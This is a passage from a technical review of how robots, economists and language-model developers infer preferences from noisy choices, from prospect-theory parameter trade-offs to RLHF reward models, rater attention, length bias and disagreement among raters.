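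However well the black-box approach predicts, it contains no reward function, so it doesn't identify what the driver wants. The structured model infers a reward function, but Swamy and colleagues did not report how close the inferred weights came to the true ones.

### When no available reward explains the behaviour

Sometimes the person's behaviour looks wrong because the robot's list of possible rewards is incomplete. For example, a woman might push a robot arm to keep a coffee cup upright when the robot's possible rewards depend only on distance from the table. If the robot treats every push as evidence about how far from the table she wants the arm, it will learn a preference she didn't mean to express.

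*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) handles this without adding bias terms. The robot estimates β together with the reward, separately for each situation. As in Virk and colleagues' games, it fixes the norm of the reward weight vector so that β has a definite meaning. If some reward explains the behaviour well, the robot infers a high β and learns from the behaviour. If none does, β is low for every candidate reward, and the robot's reward estimate changes little.

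Twelve people guided a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to a table. The robot considered efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β. One simulated demonstration was meant to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the robot did not consider. The robot then spread its belief almost evenly over all the possible weights, at the lowest values of β. These tests measured how well the robot recovered the reward, although part of the aim was for it to recover nothing when the right answer was unavailable.

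Pushes during a task need a faster method, because the robot has to respond immediately. It compares the effort in the push with the smallest effort that would have had the same effect on the features it knows:

estimated β = number of joints / (2λ × (squared effort − smallest squared effort))

Here λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. With seven joints and λ = 1, a push whose squared effort exceeds the minimum by 1 gives a β of 3.5, while an excess of 14 gives 0.25. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push straight down, so a person who pushes mostly sideways probably wants something else, even if the cup ends up slightly lower. The robot uses earlier examples in which the researchers knew what people were trying to do to convert β into a probability that it understands the push, and it learns less when that probability is low. In a comparison using pushes meant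 to keep the cup upright, a robot with a fixed β learned a false preference about the table and began to move erratically. The robot that estimated β largely avoided this.

A low β doesn't show whether the person was clumsy, biased or pursuing something missing from the list of candidate rewards. The method also works only when the behaviour fits none of those rewards. The customer who picks up sandwiches because they are by the till behaves exactly like someone who prefers sandwiches, so a robot watching her would have no reason to lower β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness as the list of rewards grows. Almost any single push will then fit one of the rewards, so the robot will need many varied examples before it can tell that no reward fits them all.

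## Structured models fitted to real choices in psychology and economics

Psychologists and economists have fitted structured human models to people's choices for decades, mostly without knowing the true reward. They want each fitted parameter to measure something about the person, such as how much she dislikes losses or how consistently she chooses. To check whether a model can do this, they run a simulation called parameter recovery:

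1. Choose values for the model's parameters.
2. Simulate someone who follows the model exactly, with those values, and answers the questions in the planned experiment.
3. Fit the same model to the simulated answers.
4. Repeat with many other values, and compare the estimates with the true ones.

This is the easiest test for a structured model, because the model is correctly specified. Passing it doesn't show that real people behave as the model assumes, but a model that fails couldn't measure their parameters even if they did.

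Some widely used models have parameters that are hard to recover from choices. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, simulated learners who made 100 choices between options that paid off with different probabilities. The simplest model had only β and a learning rate, which sets how far each result shifts the learner's expectations. The other models added a second learning rate for disappointing results, a tendency to repeat the last choice, or both. Depending on the model and parameter, the true values explained only 5 to 48 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The simplest model did best, and the one that added only a second learning rate did worst. Recovery fell sharply when the learners started with different expectations from those the model assumed.

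Spektor and Kellen describe the same problem with a real participant in a gambling task, whose choices fitted two descriptions equally well. One was that the participant had a good memory and chose impulsively but consistently. The other was that they had a poor memory, chose inconsistently and paid more attention to losses than to wins.

### Loss aversion or curvature

Prospect theory, which Kwon and colleagues used to predict how people build towers of cups, has a similar problem. It gives money the following values:

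value of a gain = (gain)^a

value of a loss = −λ × (loss)^d

Exponents below 1 compress large sums, and a λ above 1 gives losses extra weight (loss aversion). In *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) found in a recovery study that the model can produce loss aversion without λ. Spektor and Kellen explain that λ and d have such similar effects that a change in one can offset a change in the other while barely worsening the fit.

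Suppose a is 0.8, so that a gain of $70 is worth 29.9. Two descriptions of how someone feels about losses are then hard to tell apart:

| λ | d | Weight of losing $50 | Weight of losing $70 | Weight of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 | 79.6 |
| 1 | 0.963 | 43.3 | 59.9 | 84.4 |

The weights never differ by more than about 6 per cent in this range, so it would take a great many choices to tell which description is right. The difference hardly affects predictions of behaviour, but it matters a lot to an assistant that treats loss aversion as an error and tries to remove it. Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would win her $100 or lose her $70. The gain is worth 39.8 and the loss weighs 59.9, so both descriptions predict her refusal. An assistant using the first description resets λ to 1, which reduces the weight of the loss to 29.9, and concludes that she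 really wants the bet. In the second description λ is already 1, so the assistant has nothing to remove and concludes that she was right to refuse.

Nilsson and colleagues simplified the model by giving gains and losses the same exponent. This makes λ much easier to estimate, but the assumption now determines which of the two descriptions the model gives. If the second one is true, fitting the simplified model to losses of around $70 will still produce a λ of about 2. This is a case of absorption, because the estimate of λ reflects what is really the shape of her preferences.

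### Curvature or noise

In prospect theory, β can also trade off against the other parameters. Suppose someone offered either $45 for certain or a coin toss for $100 takes the certain money 70 per cent of the time. She may be mildly averse to risk and fairly consistent (a = 0.8, β = 0.76), or strongly averse to risk and less consistent (a = 0.5, β = 0.50). Asking her the same question a thousand times would not show which is true, because both pairs of values predict that she takes the certain money about 70 per cent of the time.

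Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2018), in *Psychological Parameters Have Units*, trace part of the problem to units. The formula multiplies β by a difference in value, and the exponent changes the scale of value. For someone with an exponent of 1, the difference between $100 and $81 is 19. For someone with an exponent of 0.5, it is 10 − 9 = 1. If both take the $100 equally often, the second person's β must be 19 times the first's. A researcher who compared their βs would conclude that the second person was far more careful, although the two people behaved identically on this question.

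Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that such correlations between parameters are likely in any model that combines a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule, not just in prospect theory. They also found them in models of memory and categorisation. In their simulations, the correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups of people, or links between a parameter and something measured outside the experiment.

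They found that changing the model of random error helped. One alternative is a constant error rate, under which people pick the worse option equally often however large the gap in value. The exponent then affects only which option is better, so it can no longer trade off against β. But how often people choose an option also no longer shows how strongly they prefer it.

### Differences in taste or differences in noise

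Economists who study travel and shopping have long disagreed about the same ambiguity when comparing groups of people. Suppose Dan's choices between trains imply that each extra minute lowers a train's value to him by 0.1 points and each extra pound lowers it by 0.5. For Eve the figures are 0.2 and 1. Both would pay 20p to save a minute. Either Eve cares twice as much about time and money, or she chooses more consistently.

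The proofs about scale showed that one person's choices cannot separate these two explanations. Some researchers hoped to separate them statistically across a population. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) gave each person a set of tastes and a separate scale factor that multiplied all of them. They reported that the scale factor improved the fit.

Hess and Rose (2012) reject this interpretation in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* Coefficients can all rise and fall together from person to person because of a scale factor, or because people who care more about time also care more about money. A model that lets tastes correlate freely already allows for both, and researchers cannot tell from the data how much of the correlation comes from each. Hess and Rose attribute the better fit to the more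 flexible distribution of coefficients that the extra term allows.

Their argument seems right, and it limits what we can learn about noise from a good fit. It is less of a problem for forecasts of what people will pay, because the scale factor cancels out of the ratio between time and money.

### Priors and better questions

When each person answers only a few questions, researchers often estimate everyone's parameters together. A hierarchical model estimates how a parameter is distributed across the group and uses that distribution as a prior for each person, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that hierarchical methods made estimates of individual risk preferences significantly more reliable.

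This improvement can come with worse estimates for unusual people. Suppose the loss-aversion parameter λ averages 2 in a group, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One member's own answers give an estimate of 1, with a standard error of 0.5. Bayes' rule combines the two into an estimate of 1.5. If she has no loss aversion (λ = 1), an assistant that corrects for the estimated 1.5 will wrongly remove a third of the weight she gives to losses. Pulling estimates towards 2 still reduces the average error across the group, provided the distribution assumed for the group is right.

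A hierarchical prior reduces overfitting, but it can't add information that is missing from everyone's answers. Spektor and Kellen tested a related method that bases its prior on estimates from an earlier dataset. It did not reliably improve recovery, even in a version that allowed for correlations between parameters. If the earlier estimates had the same trade-offs, the prior carried them into the new estimates.

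Changing the experiment worked better. Spektor and Kellen simulated the simplest learning model again with four designs, this time averaging over all the plausible parameter values instead of picking the single best fit. The table shows how much of the variation in the true and estimated values was shared:

| Design | Learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|
| 100 choices between two options | 83% | 52% |
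| 200 choices between two options | 91% | 62% |
| 100 choices among four options | 88% | 61% |
| 100 choices, also showing what the unchosen option would have paid | 90% | 64% |

Showing people what they had missed helped about as much as doubling the number of choices. But β remained hard to measure. In the best design, the range of plausible values for an individual still covered an average of 58 per cent of the values the model allowed. Using 2,000 choices reduced this only to 33 per cent.

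Asking a well-chosen new question can be more informative than repeating an old one. In the example of the coin toss for $100, a researcher could lower the certain amount from $45 to $30. The mildly risk-averse person would then take the certain money 3 per cent of the time and the strongly risk-averse one 56 per cent, so a handful of answers would usually tell them apart. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2021) found that commonly used sets of choices don't allow precise estimates of risk preference and consistency. To design a better set, the researcher has to know which trade-off to break before collecting the data.

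Some researchers add structure and rely on priors to keep the estimates stable. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* presents a version of prospect theory with a richer value function and separate noise levels for gains, losses and gambles that mix the two. This version could be more realistic, but it raises the same question as Ana's pension choices, which is whether someone who chooses erratically about losses finds them hard to judge or cares less about them.

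Leaving parameters out isn't always safer. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* points out that if people tend to repeat their choices whatever the result, a model that omits this tendency can give biased learning rates. Two of the paper's three models left this tendency out, and the third allowed only for repeating the most recent choice. This is one possible reason its learning rates were inconsistent between tasks.

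### Preferences and errors in language models

Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of research because they can answer thousands of questions and a researcher can assign them preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) takes advantage of this to test a structured model with terms for both preferences and errors.

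Three language models, each with around 30 billion parameters, played three games for one to five rounds. In each round, the player chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that cost the player money but helped a partner. In the collective-risk game, contributions reduced the chance of a loss for both. In the resource game, the number was the effort the player put into harvesting a shared stock that could collapse. The choices also affected an environmental score, separate from the money. The partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, so the researchers did not have to estimate what the player expected the partner to do.

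Abels and colleagues assume that the player values the final outcome as follows:

value = m × [(1 − s) × own money + s × partner's money] − q × gap between them + e × environmental score

Here s is altruism, the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner. A negative q means that the player likes inequality. Five behavioural parameters then turn values into choices:

| Parameter | What it allows for |
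|---|---|
| β | Choosing the better action more or less reliably |
| Discount factor | Giving later rounds less weight |
| Planning weight (ω) | Considering only the current round in some decisions |
| Repetition bias | Repeating or avoiding the previous action |
| Lapse rate (ε) | Choosing completely at random now and then |

The model calculates one set of probabilities for decisions that consider all remaining rounds and another for decisions that consider only the current one. The planning weight and the lapse rate then determine how it combines them:

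P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action, all rounds) + ω × P(action, current round)] + ε/11

Suppose a player contributes 4 with probability 0.5 when considering all rounds and 0.1 when considering only one. With ω = 0.25 and ε = 0.11, the combined probability is 0.89 × 0.4 + 0.01, or about 0.37.

The researchers fix the scale by requiring m, e and the size of q to add up to 1. Virk and colleagues' fixed norm served the same purpose in their games. The data then identify altruism and the rates at which the player trades money against equality and the environment. Stewart and colleagues' warning about units still applies to β, because a player that puts half its weight on the environment needs twice the β to choose between sums of money as sharply as one that cares only about money.

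The fitting also starts from priors that favour consistent choice and full planning. This resembles the near-rational starting point that made Shah and colleagues' joint method work, and it likewise depends on the players being roughly competent.

### What the better predictions show

Abels and colleagues gave the language models 23 sets of instructions with a definite target, such as caring only about the environment or equally about one's own money and the partner's. They then predicted choices in scenarios they had held back from the fitting. They compared the full model with four simpler versions:

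| Preferences | Behavioural parameters |
|---|---|
| As instructed | None fitted, almost perfect choice |
| As instructed | All five fitted |
| As instructed | Only β fitted |
| Fitted | None fitted, almost perfect choice |

The full model generally predicted better than all four. Its advantage over the second and third versions was significant on all six prediction measures in every game. So fitting the preferences improved predictions even with all five behavioural parameters available, and predictions were worse when only the preferences were fitted.

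The comparison leaves out the most obvious competitor, a Boltzmann-rational model with fitted preferences and a fitted β. The only simpler version with fitted preferences has β fixed at 10,000, which gives almost any slip a probability near zero. Beating that version shows that language models don't choose perfectly, but not that the terms for discounting, short planning, repetition and lapses improve on a fitted β. Shah and colleagues' experiments with learned planners had a similar gap.

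The players' instructions set target weights, which provide a partial check on the fitted preferences. Across the three games, the fitted preferences had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 with the targets. Most of that agreement reflects large differences between targets. The average estimates barely differed between a target weight on money of one third (0.47) and a target of one half (0.48). For players told to care only about the environment, a target of 1, the average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the resource game.

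That last figure may have arisen because the language models didn't follow the instruction in the resource game, because the game reveals little about this weight, or because the fitted preference includes an error that the five parameters don't describe. Better predictions are equally consistent with the first and third explanations. An instruction is therefore a weaker check than a known reward, since a departure from it can be a real preference or a mistake.

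Transfer between games is better evidence. Preferences fitted in one game generally correlated with those fitted in another about as strongly as the instructed preferences did, and sometimes more strongly. The estimates must therefore capture something stable, though a stable error would carry over too. When Abels and colleagues predicted choices in a new game, they transferred the preferences and behavioural parameters together, so this test cannot show whether the model had separated the two correctly. The transferred model was usually at least as accurate as a near-perfect planner with the instructed preferences, but it predicted overall outcomes less well when they moved it from the resource game to the public goods game.

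Abels and colleagues acknowledge that a low contribution could come from indifference to the partner, planning only a short way ahead, or discounting, and that fitting these together does not uniquely determine how much each one matters. Averaging over the behavioural parameters carries some of this uncertainty into the estimates, but how wide the estimates are still depends on the priors. They did not run a parameter-recovery study. An obvious next step would be to simulate players with known preferences and errors and test whether 500 scenarios per game are enough to tell these explanations apart.

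Even which model predicts best can depend on the data. Agassi and Plonsky note that a version of prospect theory won one large comparison of models of risky choice, while versions of a rival model, BEAST, won others. An analyst who inferred preferences from whichever model predicted best would therefore sometimes change their conclusions about what people want because people had been asked different questions.

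### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Abels and colleagues also gave the language models, without instructions, ten established tests of preferences and five new ones. Most were simple choices about dividing money or giving it to an environmental cause. All three models valued the partner's money about as much as their own in these tests, but their altruism was close to zero in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because it persisted in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

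Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that there is always a fact about which result shows the true preference. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, they criticise economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. For example, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001 to correct measured utilities for loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, much as the assistant did with the coin toss. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives little reason to believe that this agent exists.

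Their argument applies to a customer who chooses whichever lunch is by the till, sandwich or soup. Someone with the same feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge and reasoning ability might still want whichever lunch she saw first. Good reasoning doesn't require her to want the same lunch regardless of where it is placed, so removing her errors need not leave a single preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't identify a person's reward function. Infante and colleagues go further and question whether one exists. Parameter recovery can't settle this, because the researcher starts by giving every simulated person a true preference.

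Bernheim and Rangel (2009) had already proposed a way to do without hidden preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, they count one option as better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If the customer never chooses salad when soup is available, the rule ranks soup above salad for her. It does not rank soup against sandwiches, because her choice between them changes with their position.

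The rule requires no claim about an inner agent, but it often cannot rank the options. Taken literally, it could not rank any options for a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses each of them at least occasionally. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst set aside choices made under suspect conditions, for instance when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This makes the ranking more complete, but someone has to decide which conditions are suspect.

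Bernheim (2016) defends a narrow definition of mistakes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. He accepts that people may form their judgements on the spot instead of consulting fixed preferences. He counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options and would choose differently if she understood them, so sensitivity to context alone does not make a choice a mistake.

This seems the best available standard for deciding which bias terms an assistant may correct. It covers someone who walks to a cafe without knowing that it has closed, and a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, because each is wrong about a fact. It doesn't clearly cover loss aversion. A person may understand the coin toss perfectly and still care more about losing $70 than about winning $100, and labelling this preference λ in a model doesn't show that it is an error. A researcher can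 include such a term to predict the person's choices, but needs a separate argument for correcting it when inferring what the person wants.

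## Preference data for language models

Developers of language models infer values from a simple kind of behaviour, in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each response and is usually adapted from a language model. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that this training can turn a small error in the scores into a large change in the language model's behaviour.

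### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit the scores, developers have to assume how a rater's choice depends on them. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater picks response 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score 1 − score 2)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options with β = 1. The Boltzmann formula gives response 1 a probability of exp(score 1) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2)), and dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(score 1) produces the line above. Fixing β at 1 does no harm if β is the same for every comparison.

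The economists' derivation starts from a momentary appeal that the observer cannot see. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that the derivation works if this appeal follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). The difference between two such random amounts follows a logistic distribution, which leads to the same formula.

Training minimises a penalty of log(1 + exp(−gap)) for each comparison, where the gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one.

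Halpern and colleagues also explain that, when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, this training converges to ranking responses by the average share of comparisons each one wins, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. This assumes unlimited data and a score for each response that can be set independently. The result follows because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

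### Hard because close, hard because hidden

Raters don't examine every pair equally well. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the Bradley–Terry assumption with

log-odds of a choice = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better one response is by the intended standard, with everything relevant taken into account. Attention is a β that can vary between comparisons. The default covers influences unrelated to the true difference, such as response order or a familiar format. The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, which Xing presents as a motivation for it rather than a full derivation. In this theory, people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information, and attention is 1 divided by that cost.

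Suppose raters choose one response 55 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 0.2. The responses may be close in value, with a true difference of 0.2 and attention of 1, or raters may mostly miss a large difference, with a true difference of 4 and attention of 0.05. The Bradley–Terry model infers a small difference in both cases. The second case is more worrying, since a fluent answer with a subtle but serious flaw would look almost as good as a sound one.

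If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the Bradley–Terry scores are just the true values on a different scale. If attention varies, there may be no scores that fit. Scores require the log-odds of A over B and of B over C to add up to the log-odds of A over C. Xing gives an example in which they don't. Three responses have true values of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number:

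| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Majority if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

Every majority favours the better response. But ε + 5ε is not ε, so the Bradley–Terry model has to compromise. When ε is small and raters see each pair equally often, its fit is close to least squares. With C's score set at 0, it picks the scores a and b that minimise

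(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε. The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so the model ranks B above A.

This happens because the Borda rule ranks options by their average win rate. With ε = 0.4, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average. B wins only 40 per cent against A but 88 per cent against C, which averages 64 per cent. B ranks higher because raters can easily see its advantage over C, while A's larger advantage over C is hard to notice.

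Adding more raters would not correct the ranking, but changing the mix of comparisons could. For small ε, A ranks higher if direct comparisons of A and B make up more than half of the data. The reversal also occurs only when the majorities are weak. If the log-odds stay in the same proportions, the reversal disappears once A's majorities exceed about 65 per cent.

A cruder method gives the right result in this example. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote before fitting the model. The model then ranks responses by how many contests they win, and A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. Majority voting discards the size of each majority. Those sizes lead the model to the wrong result here, but in other cases they may be the best evidence of how much better one response is than another.

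### What free attention and defaults can explain

The obvious remedy is to fit attention and defaults along with the rewards. Xing's Proposition 3 shows why this fails without further restrictions. Take any reward values and any non-negative attention for each pair, and set

default = observed log-odds − attention × proposed difference

Suppose an analyst proposes values of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so that C is the best response and A the worst. With attention of 1 throughout, the model fits all three comparisons exactly if the defaults are 1 + ε, 2 + ε and 1 + 5ε. The analyst would conclude that raters have a strong habit of picking the worse response. The same problem arose with the man choosing between dessert and fruit.

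If the analyst rules out defaults, any values that rank A above B above C fit the data, whether 2, 1 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0. The richer model then recovers the right ranking where Bradley–Terry does not, though it does not determine the size of the differences. It does so by treating every majority preference as correct, which is safe only if nothing except merit sways the raters.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

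Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in real data, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models. The data covered 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31 per cent of the comparisons, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Xing then measured the share of variation in the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce. It was 4.2 per cent, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true and all deviations from it came from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The share is 31 per cent in the example with three responses, so the real votes fit the Bradley–Terry model much better than that example does.

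These results are good evidence that no single score per model describes the votes exactly, but weak evidence that attention is the reason. As Xing acknowledges, the votes combine many people and prompts, and people with consistent but different tastes can produce the same pattern. If a third of voters rank the models A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

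The excess over noise was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematics. Xing considers this pattern consistent with the attention account because code is hard to evaluate. But mathematics is often hard to evaluate too, and the samples for each subject were too small to settle the question. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result to p = 0.06.

### Correcting for length

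Looking for cycles cannot reveal every bias. If raters add the same amount to the log-odds of any response with bullet points, the log-odds still add up, and Bradley–Terry scores reproduce them perfectly, including the bias. Developers therefore tend to address such biases one at a time, and length is the best-known case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research reporting that longer responses are overrepresented among those raters choose, and that RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight bias like this.

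Two ways to correct for length are to balance the data so that raters no longer prefer the longer response more often, and to train a reward model with one output for length and another for everything else. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Bu and colleagues tested both in 2025. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length, but they also made the model less accurate at predicting raters' choices. On prompts where raters favoured the longer response, they more than doubled the failure rate.

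This looks like absorption, because some readers do want longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes its own length correction but acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them in the prompt. A correction that removes all correlation between length and reward would also remove part of this preference from the reward.

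But the drop in accuracy does not prove that the correction absorbed real preferences along with the bias. The raters who supplied the test labels presumably had the same bias as those who supplied the training labels, so a correction that removed only bias would also predict their choices less accurately. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a standard that doesn't depend on raters.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models for length bias using school mathematics problems, which have known answers. For each problem, they produced a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), plus a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it sees.

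All five reward models failed this test, in different directions. An older one did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but often picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer ones, which their developers had trained on data curated to remove the preference for wordiness, did worse when the correct answer was wordy, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. This correction clearly went too far, since hardly anyone who wants a brief answer would accept a wrong one.

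Fein and colleagues then corrected the reward models directly. They averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between wordy and concise correct answers, and removed the part of the activity along this direction. This narrowed the gap for models with either bias, without reducing accuracy on concise answers or significantly reducing it on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark. The method works because the researchers held correctness fixed and measured the effect of length alone. This is harder for open-ended questions, where the extra words may make the answer better.

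The method worked less well against sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and preferences for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that such features correlate with quality and with each other, so correcting for one may shift the reward to another instead of removing the bias. Similarly, in the canteen with two biases, correcting one exposed the other.

### Lowering β where bias is likely

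Horter and colleagues try to avoid this by lowering β for choices that look biased, without specifying what each bias does to the reward:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here D is a second language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. For the paper's larger dataset, k = 30 and θ = 0.4. These values make β 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5, so in practice the formula either keeps or discards each label.

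The researchers used two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, one with 205 and one with about 29,000. A typical question describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second, which cannot be more likely than the first. The researchers simulated the labels instead of using human raters. Each question received three votes for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

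They fitted a reward model to these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested the language model on new questions:

| Training | Correct, larger dataset | Correct, smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 42% | 41% |
| Fixed or random β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| β lowered where bias is likely | 68% | 49% |

On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, the improvement over the original model was not statistically significant.

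The fixed and random values of β were weak baselines, because three-quarters of the labels for every question were wrong and changing a single β only rescales the reward. The labels also followed the same pattern for every question, so only the second language model's verdicts could show which answer was correct. Training on those verdicts alone would have been a more informative comparison. Results for individual biases suggest that most of the improvement came from the verdicts. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the second model judged correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four it judged correctly less than 55 per cent of the time.

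The final test is partly independent of the method, because the datasets supply the correct answers and neither the reward model nor the second language model affects the scoring. But Horter and colleagues also used correct answers from the datasets to tune the method. They chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct from biased answers on validation questions. For the larger dataset, they also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the second model's verdicts were backwards, and reversed those verdicts. This is a fair use of known answers, but a developer would need such examples for each type of bias, and many of the prompts that raters see have no correct answer.

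One of the paper's smaller experiments shows that the choice of D matters when varying β. When D reflected only whether a question was likely to provoke bias, every label on a tricky question was discounted, including the correct ones, and accuracy on the smaller dataset was 9 per cent, no better than with a fixed β. When D reflected the answer the rater had chosen, accuracy was 55 per cent.

### Unreliable raters and raters who disagree

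A developer can vary β by rater instead of by comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, calls this approach common but objects that the same person may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. It does not settle when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to identify the quantities such models try to estimate.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which all raters share one reward function and each has a fixed β, which can be negative for someone who reliably picks the worse option. The data identify the rewards and the βs, apart from their scale, a constant and an overall sign, if the comparisons link every option to every other, directly or through a chain, and the raters are linked in the same way. Two raters are directly linked if they have both compared the same two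 options and those options differ in value.

The sign remains ambiguous because reversing the signs of all the rewards and all the βs leaves every choice probability unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner relies on the same symmetry. Hosseini and colleagues settle the sign by starting with equal trust in every rater and no initial assumption about the rewards, so that the first training steps follow the majority. In simulations, the method found the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who gave reversed answers, but in no runs with one reliable rater and three who gave reversed answers.

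These simulated raters all had the same reward function, so anyone who consistently disagreed had to be wrong. Real raters may want different things. If three raters prefer brief answers and a fourth prefers detailed ones, the model can give the fourth a negative β and treat her votes for detail as evidence for brevity. This is a severe form of absorption, because the model counts her entire preference as error and reverses it.

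A related model in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β depend on a rater's characteristics. It uses the scale factor that Fiebig, Keane and colleagues applied to shoppers and travellers. Hess and Rose's objection also applies here, because a group of raters with unusual tastes may look like a group with a low β.

Many datasets don't record who gave each label, which makes the problem harder. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of responses that splits raters evenly. At least three situations would produce this:

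| Situation | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with herself | Raters decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's preference varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer one response, half the other | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but everyone must choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices look the same whether they reflect noise, lasting disagreement between raters, or missing preferences, however many choices there are. But a developer should average out noise, tailor responses to different users when raters disagree, and ask for more information when preferences are missing. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeat questions to the same rater identify lasting disagreement, that an option to abstain identifies missing preferences, and that a developer needs both kinds of data to identify both problems. *Direct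 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that most practical methods cannot use anonymous labels to estimate how much raters' preferences vary, but that pairs of labels from the same person are enough.

Asking raters the same question twice has limits too. The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from her lasting preferences, so a rater who remembers her first answer will look too consistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers raters whose judgements shift with working conditions. If someone gives both answers at the end of a tiring session, a passing state will look like a lasting preference. A lasting tendency can also be an error, since a rater who is always misled by a confident tone will be misled both times. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that labels can reflect stable preferences, weak ones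 that depend on the context, or no preference at all.

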